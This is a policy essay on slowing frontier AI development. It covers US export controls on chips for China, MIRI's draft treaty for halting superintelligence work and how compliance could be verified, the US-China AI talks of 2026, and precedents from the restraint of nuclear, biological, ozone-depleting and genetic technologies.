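The American attempt to keep advanced chips from China is the closest thing to a test of binding limits on a rival's pace. The United States and the Netherlands have blocked sales of the most advanced chipmaking machines to China since 2019. In October 2022, Washington restricted advanced chips and more of the equipment for making them, and in December 2024 it also restricted the fast memory that AI chips need.

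The AI Futures Project estimates that these controls make computing power about 60% more expensive for Chinese companies, which spent about a quarter as much on AI chips as American companies in 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

The effect on the quality of models is much harder to see. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) concludes that the controls substantially slowed China, but explains that the controls constrain a whole industry more than any single training run. A company short of chips can still use most of those it has to train one good model and serve fewer customers. On AISI's tests, the gap narrowed while the controls were in force. That doesn't show the controls failed, because nobody knows how close China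 would be without them.

Chinese companies also still get American chips despite the export controls. By the end of 2027, American chips will supply about two-thirds of Chinese AI computing power, according to 80,000 Hours. In 2026, Chinese companies legally bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards that fall just under the export limits. Other chips are smuggled, and one network relabelled Nvidia's chips with an invented brand.

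Renting chips abroad is the main way Chinese companies get around American export rules. The rules stop Nvidia from selling its best chips to these companies but do not stop them from using the same chips in a foreign data centre. In 2025, four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with training data on hard drives in their suitcases, planning to train a model there and take it home.

If China lost the two-thirds of its computing power that comes from American chips, the American advantage in computing power would roughly triple, to about 50 times. On IFP's scale, this would add about five months to the 13-month lead. It would also delay the date when China catches up, which stopping distillation would not do. Enforcement can work. When the US government threatened to restrict shipments to Malaysia, Malaysia began to require export permits, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore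 fell by about 80%.

Chinese chipmakers cannot yet make up such a shortfall. According to The Decoder, an analysis cited by Anthropic projects that Huawei will produce only 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Memory is a bottleneck, and Huawei could put Chinese-made memory in only about 16% of its AI chips this year. But the shortage may not last. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026) points out that Chinese policymakers have an incentive to build their own supply chain. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* explains that Beijing can also retaliate by restricting rare earths, which American weapons makers need.

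### Amodei against Huang

Amodei wants the United States not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and distillation (copying a model by training on its outputs). In his November essay, he also proposes trying to coordinate with China on safety. Anthropic has argued that closing the loopholes for chips and distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. These restrictions would also protect Anthropic from Chinese competitors.

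Jensen Huang says Nvidia has lost its Chinese market because of the controls. He would rather sell China more chips so that Chinese developers keep using American technology. He has called China "nanoseconds behind" in chipmaking, but Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, rejects that claim in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*. Huang has an even more obvious interest than Amodei, since he sells the chips.

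Huang is probably right that controls encourage China to build its own industry, but China seems to want independence whether or not the United States sells it chips. When the American government approved sales of Nvidia's H200, one of its top chips, in January 2026, Beijing told its AI companies to hold off on buying it in order to protect Chinese chipmakers. For a country that plans to slow down, the case for controls is therefore stronger than the case for sales, at least over the few years in which Huawei remains far behind.

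Qian doubts that a larger lead would make Americans willing to slow down. Nobody Qian asked in Washington had a clear answer about how large a lead would be enough. If no lead is ever large enough, "get ahead first" can justify postponing regulation forever.

### Whether developers would leave

A company could also try to escape an American law by moving abroad. It would still need chips, and the United States controls who may buy the best ones. A country that welcomed the company would risk the kind of pressure that worked on Malaysia. The company would also have to take its models with it, and the government could try to stop that with export controls like those it placed on Fable 5. Even after the move, an American law could apply to any company that sells to Americans, as the EU's law does for companies that sell to Europeans.

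Renting is again the weak point. ByteDance runs a cluster of Nvidia's best chips in Norway, and a developer from a friendly country would attract less suspicion. Congress would need to regulate how American chips are used abroad, as well as where they go.

Researchers can move more easily than data centres, but few have. Of 100 AI researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still there in 2025, according to Qian. Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth as much and have fewer chips for experiments. A strict compute cap would reduce America's advantage in chips for capabilities researchers, so some of them might leave. Qian expects any loss to be too small to change who leads during a slowdown.

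## International agreements and how they would be verified

If finding a way to control superintelligence takes longer than the United States can stay ahead of China, China has to slow down too. Neither government would slow down on trust, so an agreement needs limits that each can check on the other's territory. The two governments have not begun to negotiate such limits, but outside groups have drafted complete treaties.

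The most detailed draft comes from Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work on governance at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose leaders think that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. That belief explains why the draft would stop all progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. People could keep using the AI they already have.

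### A halt run by the United States and China

The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council that decides by consensus, so each would have a veto. A technical body would do the daily work. In an emergency, its director could tighten a limit immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both countries approved it. Other countries could join the coalition, and the council would decide whether to give them seats. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, could accept inspections without signing the agreement, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

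The limits on training depend on how many operations a run uses:

- Above 10²⁴ operations, training is banned.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, it needs approval and monitoring.
- Below 10²², anyone may train without asking.
- Models that already exist may receive at most 10²³ operations of further training.

The ban starts at a tenth of the training compute at which the EU presumes systemic risk, and a hundredth of California's threshold. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the frontier in mid-2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so it would have been illegal. Between 50 and 100 models had passed the limit by then. The draft lets people keep running them, partly because nobody could recall the ones whose weights are public.

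A run in the middle band could start only after an American and a Chinese inspector, both physically present, had approved it in writing. The inspectors would see the code and the data, and the developer could use only techniques on an approved list. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a version that accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is less strict, because it lets a run go ahead if the agency does not respond within 30 days. Its council of 15 countries decides mostly by majority, which is fairer to other countries but gives less weight to the American and Chinese governments, without which no agreement would work.

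The draft relies mainly on controlling chips. It measures their computing power in units of the H100, an Nvidia chip that was the industry standard for some years. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a declared and monitored facility. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely. Each country would send the technical body a register of its chips within 120 days, update it every 90 days, and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips.

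The draft also restricts research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or much cheaper to train, along with work on better AI chips and on training methods that don't need a large data centre. It would ban some of this research and allow some under supervision. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or self-driving cars, could continue.

#### What happens when someone breaks the agreement

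A country that suspects a breach can ask for an explanation, which is due within five days. It can also ask for a challenge inspection, a visit to a suspicious site at short notice. Once the council agrees, the host has 24 hours to let inspectors in. Each country can face up to 20 challenge inspections a year.

But the council must agree by consensus, so either of its first two members, the countries most likely to suspect each other, could veto an inspection of its own territory. In the book's version, a majority of the 15 members is enough. Scher and colleagues rely instead on each country's spies and satellites, and on informants, to whom the other members would offer asylum. A veto would also arouse suspicion, though a country might use one just to protect an unrelated military secret.

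The council can respond to a violation by demanding more monitoring, taking away AI hardware or calling for sanctions. As a last resort, any member may sabotage a project, seize its chips or bomb it, and the others promise not to retaliate. This also applies to projects in countries that never joined. The draft states the threat openly, on the reasoning that an explicit threat deters better than an implied one.

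The threat to disable a country's projects may be credible against a small country. It is much less credible between the United States and China, because each might need nuclear weapons to disable the other's projects. The realistic penalty they can impose on each other is to start racing again, which is enough in a trust dilemma but may not be in a prisoner's dilemma.

A country may leave with 12 months' notice, but it must first surrender its larger chip clusters or make them unusable. A nuclear power seems unlikely to comply. Scher and colleagues mention stronger safeguards, such as switches that let each country permanently shut off the other's chips, but leave them out of the draft. They also considered eliminating AI chips entirely, after which a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against this because existing AI is useful, and they accept that a country that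 openly broke the agreement would still have chips ready to use.

The agreement has no end date. The two governments would lift the restrictions when, for example, researchers had a several-year record of solving alignment problems and experts agreed on which methods work. No other proposal is so deliberately designed to last until someone has solved the control problem. Its weakness is that either government can end it.

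*A Narrow Path*, from Andrea Miotti's group ControlAI, proposes a 20-year moratorium on the most powerful models. In each country, a regulator independent of politicians would license developers and could shut down their training runs. The plan relies more on countries to police themselves than MIRI's draft does, because MIRI's draft would put foreign inspectors on site.

### What inspectors could check

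Chip production is the easiest stage to watch because so few companies take part. According to Scher and colleagues, TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, probably only two or three of its plants make most of those used in AI chips, and two or three companies dominate memory production. The Dutch company ASML makes all of the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits. Inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to a declared data centre. China's own growing supply chain is the main exception. Inspectors would need access to it too, and any plant they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

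Chips that already exist are harder to account for. A single H100 draws 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts before cooling, which takes large power lines and substations that satellites can see. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably find data centres with as few as about 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect detection to become quite difficult below 100. For the smaller sites, governments would depend on sales records, inspections, interviews with technicians and informants. Scher and colleagues also estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, and those chips are missing from ordinary sales records.

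The draft starts with the largest clusters, which are the easiest to find and the most dangerous. If one H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, as the draft assumes, 16 of them would need two years to reach the banned level.

| Size of cluster, in H100s | Monitoring begins by | Time for the smallest cluster in the group to reach 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|
| Over 10,000 | Day 1 | 28 hours |
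| 1,000 to 10,000 | Day 10 | 12 days |
| 100 to 1,000 | Day 100 | 117 days |
| 16 to 100 | Year 2 | 2 years |

Each deadline falls at about the time the smallest cluster in the group could finish a forbidden run, although larger ones could finish sooner. The treaty's text gives countries 120 days to locate and gather all these clusters, which is hard to reconcile with the last row and less realistic than the appendix.

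#### Telling training from other work

After finding a data centre, inspectors would still need to know what its chips were doing. The draft provides for resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, and measurements of power, heat and network traffic. Operators would declare what they ran, and inspectors could rerun some of it to check that the results matched. With the methods of 2025, training needs far more communication between chips than answering customers' questions does, so inspectors could also require cables that are fast enough to serve customers but too slow for training. If inspectors still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the chips would have to be switched off.

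Most of this needs people on site, because today's chips are not secure enough for their own reports to be trusted. A 2024 assessment by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers, on which MIRI's team relies, estimated that workable but less secure monitoring could be built into chips within months. It estimated that a version competent governments would struggle to defeat, provided they also faced serious consequences if caught, would take two to five years. In late 2025, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress since the assessment and still thought two to five more years was the best estimate. Refitting existing chips would take another one or two years, for a total of three to seven. Waiting for new chips to replace the old ones would take longer.

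An agreement signed now would therefore begin with inspectors and cameras. These are adequate for checking whether a data centre is training a large model at all, but much less suited to checking whether that model is a permitted one or slightly better. A treaty that halts training is so much harder to sign than one that slows it, but it is easier to verify. Amodei's waiting period, which is hard to check even within one country, would be harder still to check between rival states.

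A related assumption in MIRI's draft has held up poorly. The draft concentrates on training because, in August 2025, it was not obvious that running existing models could contribute much to building superintelligence. Fifteen months later, METR's best guess was that AI accounted for most of the acceleration at Anthropic. If running a finished model can advance AI research, inspectors also have to watch what people use it for. Scher and colleagues expected this and warned that controls on use would be more invasive. Companies already scan conversations for attempts to make biological weapons, but it is unclear how thorough those scans are, and a foreign government would have to believe the results.

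#### Keeping track of researchers

Verifying a ban on AI research requires keeping track of the people who could do it. By the draft's estimate, the leading companies employ roughly 5,000 technical staff, of whom a few hundred may be critical to frontier models. Inspectors could interview them, track where they work and place auditors in organisations that used to do AI research. They could also check permitted training runs for unapproved techniques, which would suggest that someone had done banned research.

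These methods would probably reveal a large programme, because it needs many people and one of them may talk. They are poor at detecting a small team with a new idea and ordinary computers. The interviews may also be of limited use, because a researcher's own government may sit in on them to prevent misconduct, and few people would accuse their government while an official listened.

Verification is also limited at military and intelligence sites. The draft allows more automated monitoring and less foreign access there because no government would accept anything else, but these are the sites a suspicious rival would most want to see. This kind of verification can make a secret project slower, smaller and more likely to be discovered, but it cannot prove that none exists. A rival country has to decide whether that is good enough.

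### How a fixed cap loosens

A fixed cap on computing power loosens as algorithms improve, even if everyone obeys it. If efficiency improves by a factor g each year, then after t years a run at the cap achieves what would at first have taken

original cap × gᵗ operations

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed for a given capability has fallen threefold each year. At that rate, after three years, a training run at a fixed cap could achieve what originally took 27 times as much computing power. If algorithms improved sixfold each year, the multiple would be 216. Even at the slower rate, after one year a legal run of 10²⁴ operations could match the original training of DeepSeek-V3, which the draft agreement set its limit to exclude.

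The obvious reply is to lower the cap as fast as algorithms improve. The next table applies this to MIRI's numbers.

| After three years | Threefold a year | Sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| A run of 10²⁴ operations equals an original run of | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.2 × 10²⁶ |
| Cap needed to hold capability constant | 3.7 × 10²² | 4.6 × 10²¹ |
| Largest cluster that may go unmonitored, if it shrinks equally | 0.6 of an H100 | 0.07 of an H100 |

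The draft allows the cap to be lowered, but as the last row shows, a lower cap takes fewer chips to break. Within three years inspectors would have to monitor single chips, and eventually home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider wrong as well as impractical. The halt is supposed to last for decades, and threefold progress each year compounds to a factor of about 59,000 in ten years.

That is why the draft restricts research as well as computing power. Suppose the restrictions and the shortage of chips for experiments reduced the improvement from threefold to one and a half times a year. After three years, the cap would permit 3.4 times the original training instead of 27 times. After ten years, it would permit 58 times. The technical body would still have to lower the cap, but much more slowly, and it could test newly trained models to see how much their abilities had changed.

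An average rate also hides sudden jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that one invention, the transformer (the design behind nearly all current language models), cut the computing power required by a factor of 7.2, or almost two years of ordinary progress at once. Another such invention could make a cap obsolete before officials had met to discuss it. The threefold annual rate also dates from before AI did much of the research. If AI has since doubled the pace of algorithmic progress, which is the low end of Cotra's range, the computing power required now falls by a factor of 3² = 9 a year. An agreement would slow that progress, but it would start from a faster rate than its drafters had in mind.

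### Would China, or anyone, comply?

Keegan McBride and Adam Thierer oppose AI safety treaties altogether. In *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties* (2025), they argue that countries cheat on treaties when their security or prosperity is at stake, and that American restraint would let rivals catch up. They also doubt that countries could agree on what "safe" or "aligned" AI means when people within one country cannot. In their view, nuclear weapons were easier to control because they needed rare, expensive or bulky components and the goal was clear. Checking compliance with an AI treaty would take deep access to models, data and code, which they think nobody would grant.

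MIRI's draft agreement partly answers McBride and Thierer's objections. Inspectors can count computing operations without agreeing on what an aligned model is. The draft also assumes that governments will try to cheat, so most of its articles are about verification. Frontier AI still depends on rare and expensive chips. McBride and Thierer had already argued that training is rapidly getting cheaper. They are right, and this is their best point, but it supports signing early at least as well as it supports not signing.

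In 2025 it was reasonable to predict that companies would refuse to give outsiders access, but in 2026 METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic. However, METR is an American nonprofit that Anthropic invited. Under the treaty, Chinese officials would examine American developers' training code and data, and American officials would examine Chinese developers'. The draft forbids inspectors to take any data away, but they could still remember what they saw. Methods that confirm how a chip was used without exposing the work on it would help a great deal, but they still need development.

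Scher and colleagues concede part of the objection about the American lead, since their agreement would give up that lead. They argue that a lead is worth little if the winner cannot control what it builds. Readers who think loss of control is very unlikely will side with McBride and Thierer, even if inspections improve.

#### Chinese institutions

China raises more specific doubts, especially about plans like *A Narrow Path* that need a regulator free from political pressure, which a one-party state doesn't have. Chinese regulators enforce rules in campaigns when the leadership wants results, and may ignore violations when it doesn't. Local officials win promotion through growth and investment, so they have reason to protect a successful AI company in their province. During the clean-air campaign that began in 2013, local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported pollution to protect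 their industries. Companies in fiercely competitive markets have also often evaded rules, and their internal oversight boards tend to be weak.

These problems have partial remedies. Reporting on pollution improved after Beijing sent its own inspection teams, bypassing local governments. In civil nuclear power, the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects Chinese sites alongside Chinese bodies that belong to Party-led ministries. These bodies are not independent, but the system works reasonably well because they are competent and others can check them. The Communist Party also has committees inside many technology companies, which could enforce a limit quickly if the leadership wanted it. American regulators can also come under political pressure, as the secret order against Fable 5 suggests.

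None of this helps if China's leaders themselves decide to stop complying. They will have less reason to comply once China can make its own chips and no longer needs foreign ones. A treaty could offset this with lasting benefits, such as a guaranteed share of the gains from safe AI. Chinese leaders also worry that the United States would abandon an agreement, because it has left arms treaties when its priorities changed.

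Another objection is that officials who register chips, approve training runs and track researchers from job to job could abuse those powers, most easily in countries that already watch their citizens closely. Scher and colleagues accept this risk but think an uncontrolled race is worse, because it could leave a superintelligence in the hands of perhaps one to ten people. That comparison holds only if superintelligence is coming soon; otherwise, the surveillance would be the larger danger.

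### Trade as a means of enforcement

The draft reserves sanctions and bombing for emergencies and would otherwise enforce the agreement through trade. It would presume approval for sales of AI chips between members and refusal for sales to outsiders. Sales of chipmaking machines, even between members, would need the consent of both the United States and China, since a country could join, build factories and then leave. These rules would give a government that wanted modern AI for its hospitals and businesses a reason to sign. The incentive is strong as long as nearly all good chips come from member countries.

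The United States already uses chips in this way, though against China rather than in cooperation with it. On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department moved to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in foreign data centres. Shipments of such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil now need a licence, except for companies with American headquarters, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. Trump then suggested that China might be able to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced.

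The rule shows that a government can regulate chips in third countries, which any treaty would require, but it also uses up goodwill that a treaty would need. The rule is compatible with a treaty only if Washington is willing at some point to trade access to chips for verified limits, but Trump has described relaxing restrictions as a matter of waiting until the chips are old.

#### Market access and the middle powers

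Countries without frontier developers can instead use access to their customers as leverage. Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr propose that India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and EU members act together, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026). A developer could sell in their combined markets only if its models had passed pre-release safety tests and an independent audit. The countries would also share testing facilities and an incident-reporting system. They could agree on common red lines before an AI summit in Geneva in June 2027. More than 30 political leaders have already endorsed a call for an international AI agency.

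A major advantage of the proposal is that it doesn't need Washington or Beijing to agree first. Its force depends on how much of a developer's sales come from the combined markets. If they accounted for two-fifths, then within about 27 days losing them would cost the developer as much as the EU's largest fine. The loss would keep growing, so the developer could not treat it as a fixed penalty and decide to pay.

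AI companies and the United States would also have leverage over the group, however. McBride and Thierer note that several AI companies have refused to release models in Europe because of its rules. If the group lost the best models, its own businesses would complain. The United States could retaliate with tariffs or by withholding chips. Brazil is on both LaForge and Orr's list and the new American list of countries that need a licence.

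Tests before release also don't cover models that developers use only internally. The middle powers could go further and admit only developers that accept inspectors or limits during training. That would be much closer to regulating American and Chinese companies at home, and both governments would presumably resist it. As proposed, the scheme would probably make products safer and could create a testing system that a later treaty could use.

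### Where American and Chinese talks stand

Trump and Xi agreed in Washington in September 2026 to hold regular talks on AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about incidents. The White House calls the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue, but Trump uses "super intelligence", or SI, to mean AI in general. The Chinese text calls them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), which quotes both texts. The passages on AI provide for an exchange of views on risks and benefits, with the next round due by the end of November, but they set no limits and require no inspections.

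On 10 November, Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said he expected the US and China to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep people in command of the technology, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He added that nobody should have illusions about the two countries' differences.

The two leaders met again for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports an agreement on AI safety, but the phrase "minimum guardrails" is unconfirmed and may overstate what they agreed. Bessent described a narrower agreement the next day, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). He said the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions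 that involve AI, and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported that Xi wanted the two countries to work together to keep AI under human control.

A rule about military decisions would not limit how capable a model may become. On the day of the meeting, Trump told other Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). In the same speech, he said AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. Xi has called for international cooperation on AI, especially with developing countries, but wider access to AI is a different goal from slower development, and he has not proposed a cap on capability either.

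MIRI's plan includes modest steps like these. Governments would start with joint declarations and secure channels, then tell each other confidentially about their most dangerous systems and give notice of large training runs. They would negotiate limits and test ways to verify them only after that. The incident channel fits early in this sequence. Notice of large training runs would be a sensible next request, because it requires little and would give each side something to check against its own intelligence. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, and their trade truce runs out on 10 January.

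## Earlier attempts to restrain a technology

People who draft AI treaties borrow heavily from arms control, assuming that what restrained earlier technologies could also restrain AI. Five precedents come up often: the 1974 pause in genetic engineering, the treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, the phase-out of chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and the restraint on editing genes that children inherit.

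### When scientists restrained themselves

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species, creating what is called recombinant DNA. Some feared that they might create new pathogens, as Michigan Public (2025) recounts. In 1974, leading molecular biologists announced a voluntary pause in a letter in *Science* and *Nature*, according to *A Controversy On Tape*. The pause covered only two kinds of experiment, which *Trust in Science* describes as making self-copying DNA that carried genes for bacterial toxins or antibiotic resistance, and joining self-copying DNA to the DNA of cancer-causing and other animal viruses.

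*Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment* explains that the pause was to last until an international conference had assessed the risks. The conference met seven months later at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with rules that required stricter containment for experiments judged riskier. American officials relaxed those rules in the early 1980s. Together, the pause and the rules probably delayed the research by two or three years at most.

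*Another Asilomar?*, in The Scientist, calls the pause "widely accepted". Breaking it would have given a scientist only a few months' lead on results that would have been awkward to publish. But many scientists wanted to get back to work. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, Francis Black of Yale warned at an earlier meeting that precautions would slow cancer research and said "it behooves us to accept some risk".

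The technique's inventors also stood to profit from a patent application. South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025) reports that one organiser found out about the application and kept quiet, because it would have made the conference look like a way to restart research so that the inventors could get rich. Since he didn't tell the participants, the patent is unlikely to explain how most of them judged the risks.

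Asilomar is the only one of the five cases in which people stopped, worked out how to proceed safely and started again. Advocates of pacing hope for the same with superintelligence. But the biologists had an easier problem, because they could use sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them. The new organisms also proved much less dangerous than some had feared, so nobody knows whether the rules would have contained a serious threat.

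Scientists made a similar appeal in 2015, when they called for a halt to editing human embryos in ways that later generations would inherit. Many countries already had laws against it. Then, in November 2018, He Jiankui, a researcher in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. Several foreign scientists knew about his plans, but none stopped him. A third edited child was born the next year. A Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison, China tightened its law, and no other researcher announced a similar birth in the following years.

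The restraint survived this breach partly because anyone who broke it had little to gain. A country gets almost nothing from a few edited children, whose advantages, if any, would take decades to appear. Couples who fear passing on a disease can usually have their embryos screened instead.

### Weapons treaties with and without inspectors

The temptation to build nuclear weapons is much stronger, since they can protect a government from invasion. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, five countries kept their nuclear weapons. The other parties promised not to acquire any and gained access to civil nuclear technology. The treaty has 191 parties. It generally gets credit for limiting the number of nuclear states, according to the notes to the draft AI treaty that accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Even so, India, Pakistan and Israel, which never signed,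 acquired nuclear weapons, as did North Korea, which signed but later left.

Each country agrees the details of its inspections with the International Atomic Energy Agency. At first, inspectors mostly visited sites that governments had declared. Iraq, which belonged to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, ran a secret weapons programme that inspectors uncovered only after the Gulf War of 1991. Later, the agency gained wider powers in countries that accept them. Inspectors did better in North Korea, where samples taken in 1992 suggested that the country had made more plutonium than it admitted. But the agency relies on other governments to stop a breach, and they did not prevent North Korea from testing a bomb in 2006.

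The Biological Weapons Convention took effect on 26 March 1975, a month after Asilomar (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025, *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*). It bans biological weapons but does not provide for regular inspections. The United States had ended its own programme in 1969 without waiting for a treaty, and it gave up little by doing so because it still had nuclear weapons.

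The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and secretly expanded its biological weapons programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth but could not prove it. A senior scientist from the programme defected in 1989. In 1992, 17 years after the treaty took effect, Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the programme had existed.

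The Soviet programme had several times as many people as MIRI's team counts on the technical staff of the leading AI companies, yet it was 14 years before a senior insider reached the West. This counts against plans that rely on informants, as MIRI's draft partly does. A one-party state can keep secrets better than a Californian company, but an AI treaty would have to work in both places. However, a huge data centre is hard to hide from satellites, unlike a weapons laboratory, which can pass for a vaccine factory.

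### The ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the clearest success of the five. It restricts CFCs and other chemicals that destroy the ozone that protects life from ultraviolet light. Manufacturers used CFCs in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. The first version of the treaty would have roughly halved the use of the main CFCs. Governments later agreed to phase them out, and every country joined.

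Relatively few companies made CFCs, and they could develop substitutes. DuPont, the largest producer, had long resisted limits, but in 1986 it supported an international one. A common rule would create a market for its more expensive substitutes and bind its foreign competitors too, so its change of position fits Bueno de Mesquita's point that companies may want industry-wide rules out of self-interest. Treaty members also restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out, and rich members helped poorer ones pay for the change.

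Members can vote to tighten the limits on chemicals the treaty already covers, and the new limits bind all members without new ratification. A compute cap would also need regular tightening and could use a similar procedure.

Some companies broke the ban. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2013, and other researchers later traced roughly half of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the discovery. The scientists found the breach by sampling the air, without entering any factories. AI development would be harder to monitor from a distance, because the heat from a data centre can show that chips are running but not what they are computing.

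### How frontier AI compares

| Case | Gain from defecting | Who could defect | Visibility of a breach | Substitute | Duration | What sustained or ended restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA pause | Small: a few months' lead | Well-equipped biology laboratories | High once someone published | Other, safer experiments | About 7 months | Ended when scientists agreed safety rules |
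| Nuclear treaty | Large: protection from attack | Dozens of industrial states | Medium: large plants, but Iraq hid its programme | Protection by a nuclear ally | Since 1970, with four new nuclear states | Alliances, inspections and pressure |
| Biological weapons treaty | Uncertain | Most states with a drug industry | Low | Nuclear and conventional weapons | Since 1975, but the Soviet Union cheated for years | Doubts about the weapons' usefulness, and revulsion |
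| Ozone treaty | Small: cheaper production | A limited number of manufacturers | High, through air samples | Other chemicals | Since 1989, with some cheating | Substitutes, trade limits and aid |
| Heritable gene editing | Small for a country; fame for a scientist | Many laboratories and clinics | Low until someone announces a birth | Embryo screening | Since 2015, with one known breach | National laws and stigma |
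| Frontier AI | Possibly decisive | A handful of companies, mainly in two countries | High for large training runs, low for research and internal use | Existing and specialised AI, but perhaps no military equivalent | Voluntary pauses of days to months | So far, the companies' own decisions |

Few companies could defect from limits on frontier AI, which is encouraging and resembles the ozone case, but a defector might gain a lot, as in the nuclear case. The software side of AI research is closer to the biological weapons case, because a small team can do it in an ordinary office. Restraint lasted longest and was breached least where defecting brought little gain or where a substitute met the same need. Businesses and hospitals could manage for years with existing AI, but a government that expects superintelligence to decide the balance of power would not accept it as a substitute.

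The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty shows that countries can forgo a technology even when it offers a large advantage, but it mostly restrained countries that did not yet have the weapons. An AI agreement would have to restrain the leaders first. The closest precedent is the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of 1991, which limited the United States and the Soviet Union to 6,000 deployed warheads each, on 1,600 missiles and bombers. Each could still destroy the other after the cuts, so neither had to give up its main protection. An agreement to stop at a particular level of AI could work the same way if both countries were already near that level. A country that was behind and feared staying behind would find it much harder to accept.

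Earlier agreements could also survive some failures. Four more countries acquired nuclear weapons and no nuclear war followed, and the ozone layer kept recovering despite the illegal CFCs. According to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a single superintelligence would be as dangerous as a mass nuclear exchange. If that is right, an AI treaty could not survive even one country building a superintelligence.

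### Whether societies decline valuable technologies

In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, disputes the idea that people inevitably build whatever is valuable. She lists technologies that she thinks safety or ethical concerns have drastically slowed, including nuclear power, genetically modified food, geoengineering and human cloning. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacteria killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. Without any explicit agreement, countries with very different cultures also became similarly cautious about altering human genes.

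Progress can be slow even when nobody objects to it. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939. Grace concludes that economic forces are "feebler than commonly thought".

She presents the list as guesses, and some entries are weak. Nuclear power still supplies nearly a tenth of the world's electricity, so societies have slowed it more than they have rejected it. Penicillin supports the opposite conclusion about races, because once the Second World War made the drug militarily valuable, the American and British governments helped get it into mass production within about five years. She was also writing only weeks after ChatGPT launched, before investors put huge sums into AI.

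None of the peaceful technologies on Grace's list, such as human cloning and genetically modified maize, offered a country the strategic advantage over its rivals that many people expect from AI. The list also includes nuclear and biological weapons, but Grace herself wonders whether such weapons are simply not useful, and the great powers kept their nuclear ones. In *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, Muhammad Amir argues that states will not restrain a technology they associate with survival and military advantage.

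Grace had already considered the idea of a prize and argues that it is worth little if winning kills the winner. In her game, each of two players can build AI at a cost of 1. A player who builds alone takes everything the other owns, worth 10. But if anyone builds, there is a probability p that both players lose everything. The payoffs to one player are

rival holds back: 0 for holding back, 9 − 20p for building

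rival builds: −10 for holding back, −1 − 10p for building

If p is below 45%, building is the better choice whatever the rival does. If p is above 90%, building is never the better choice. Between those values, each player does best by copying the other, so the game is a trust dilemma.

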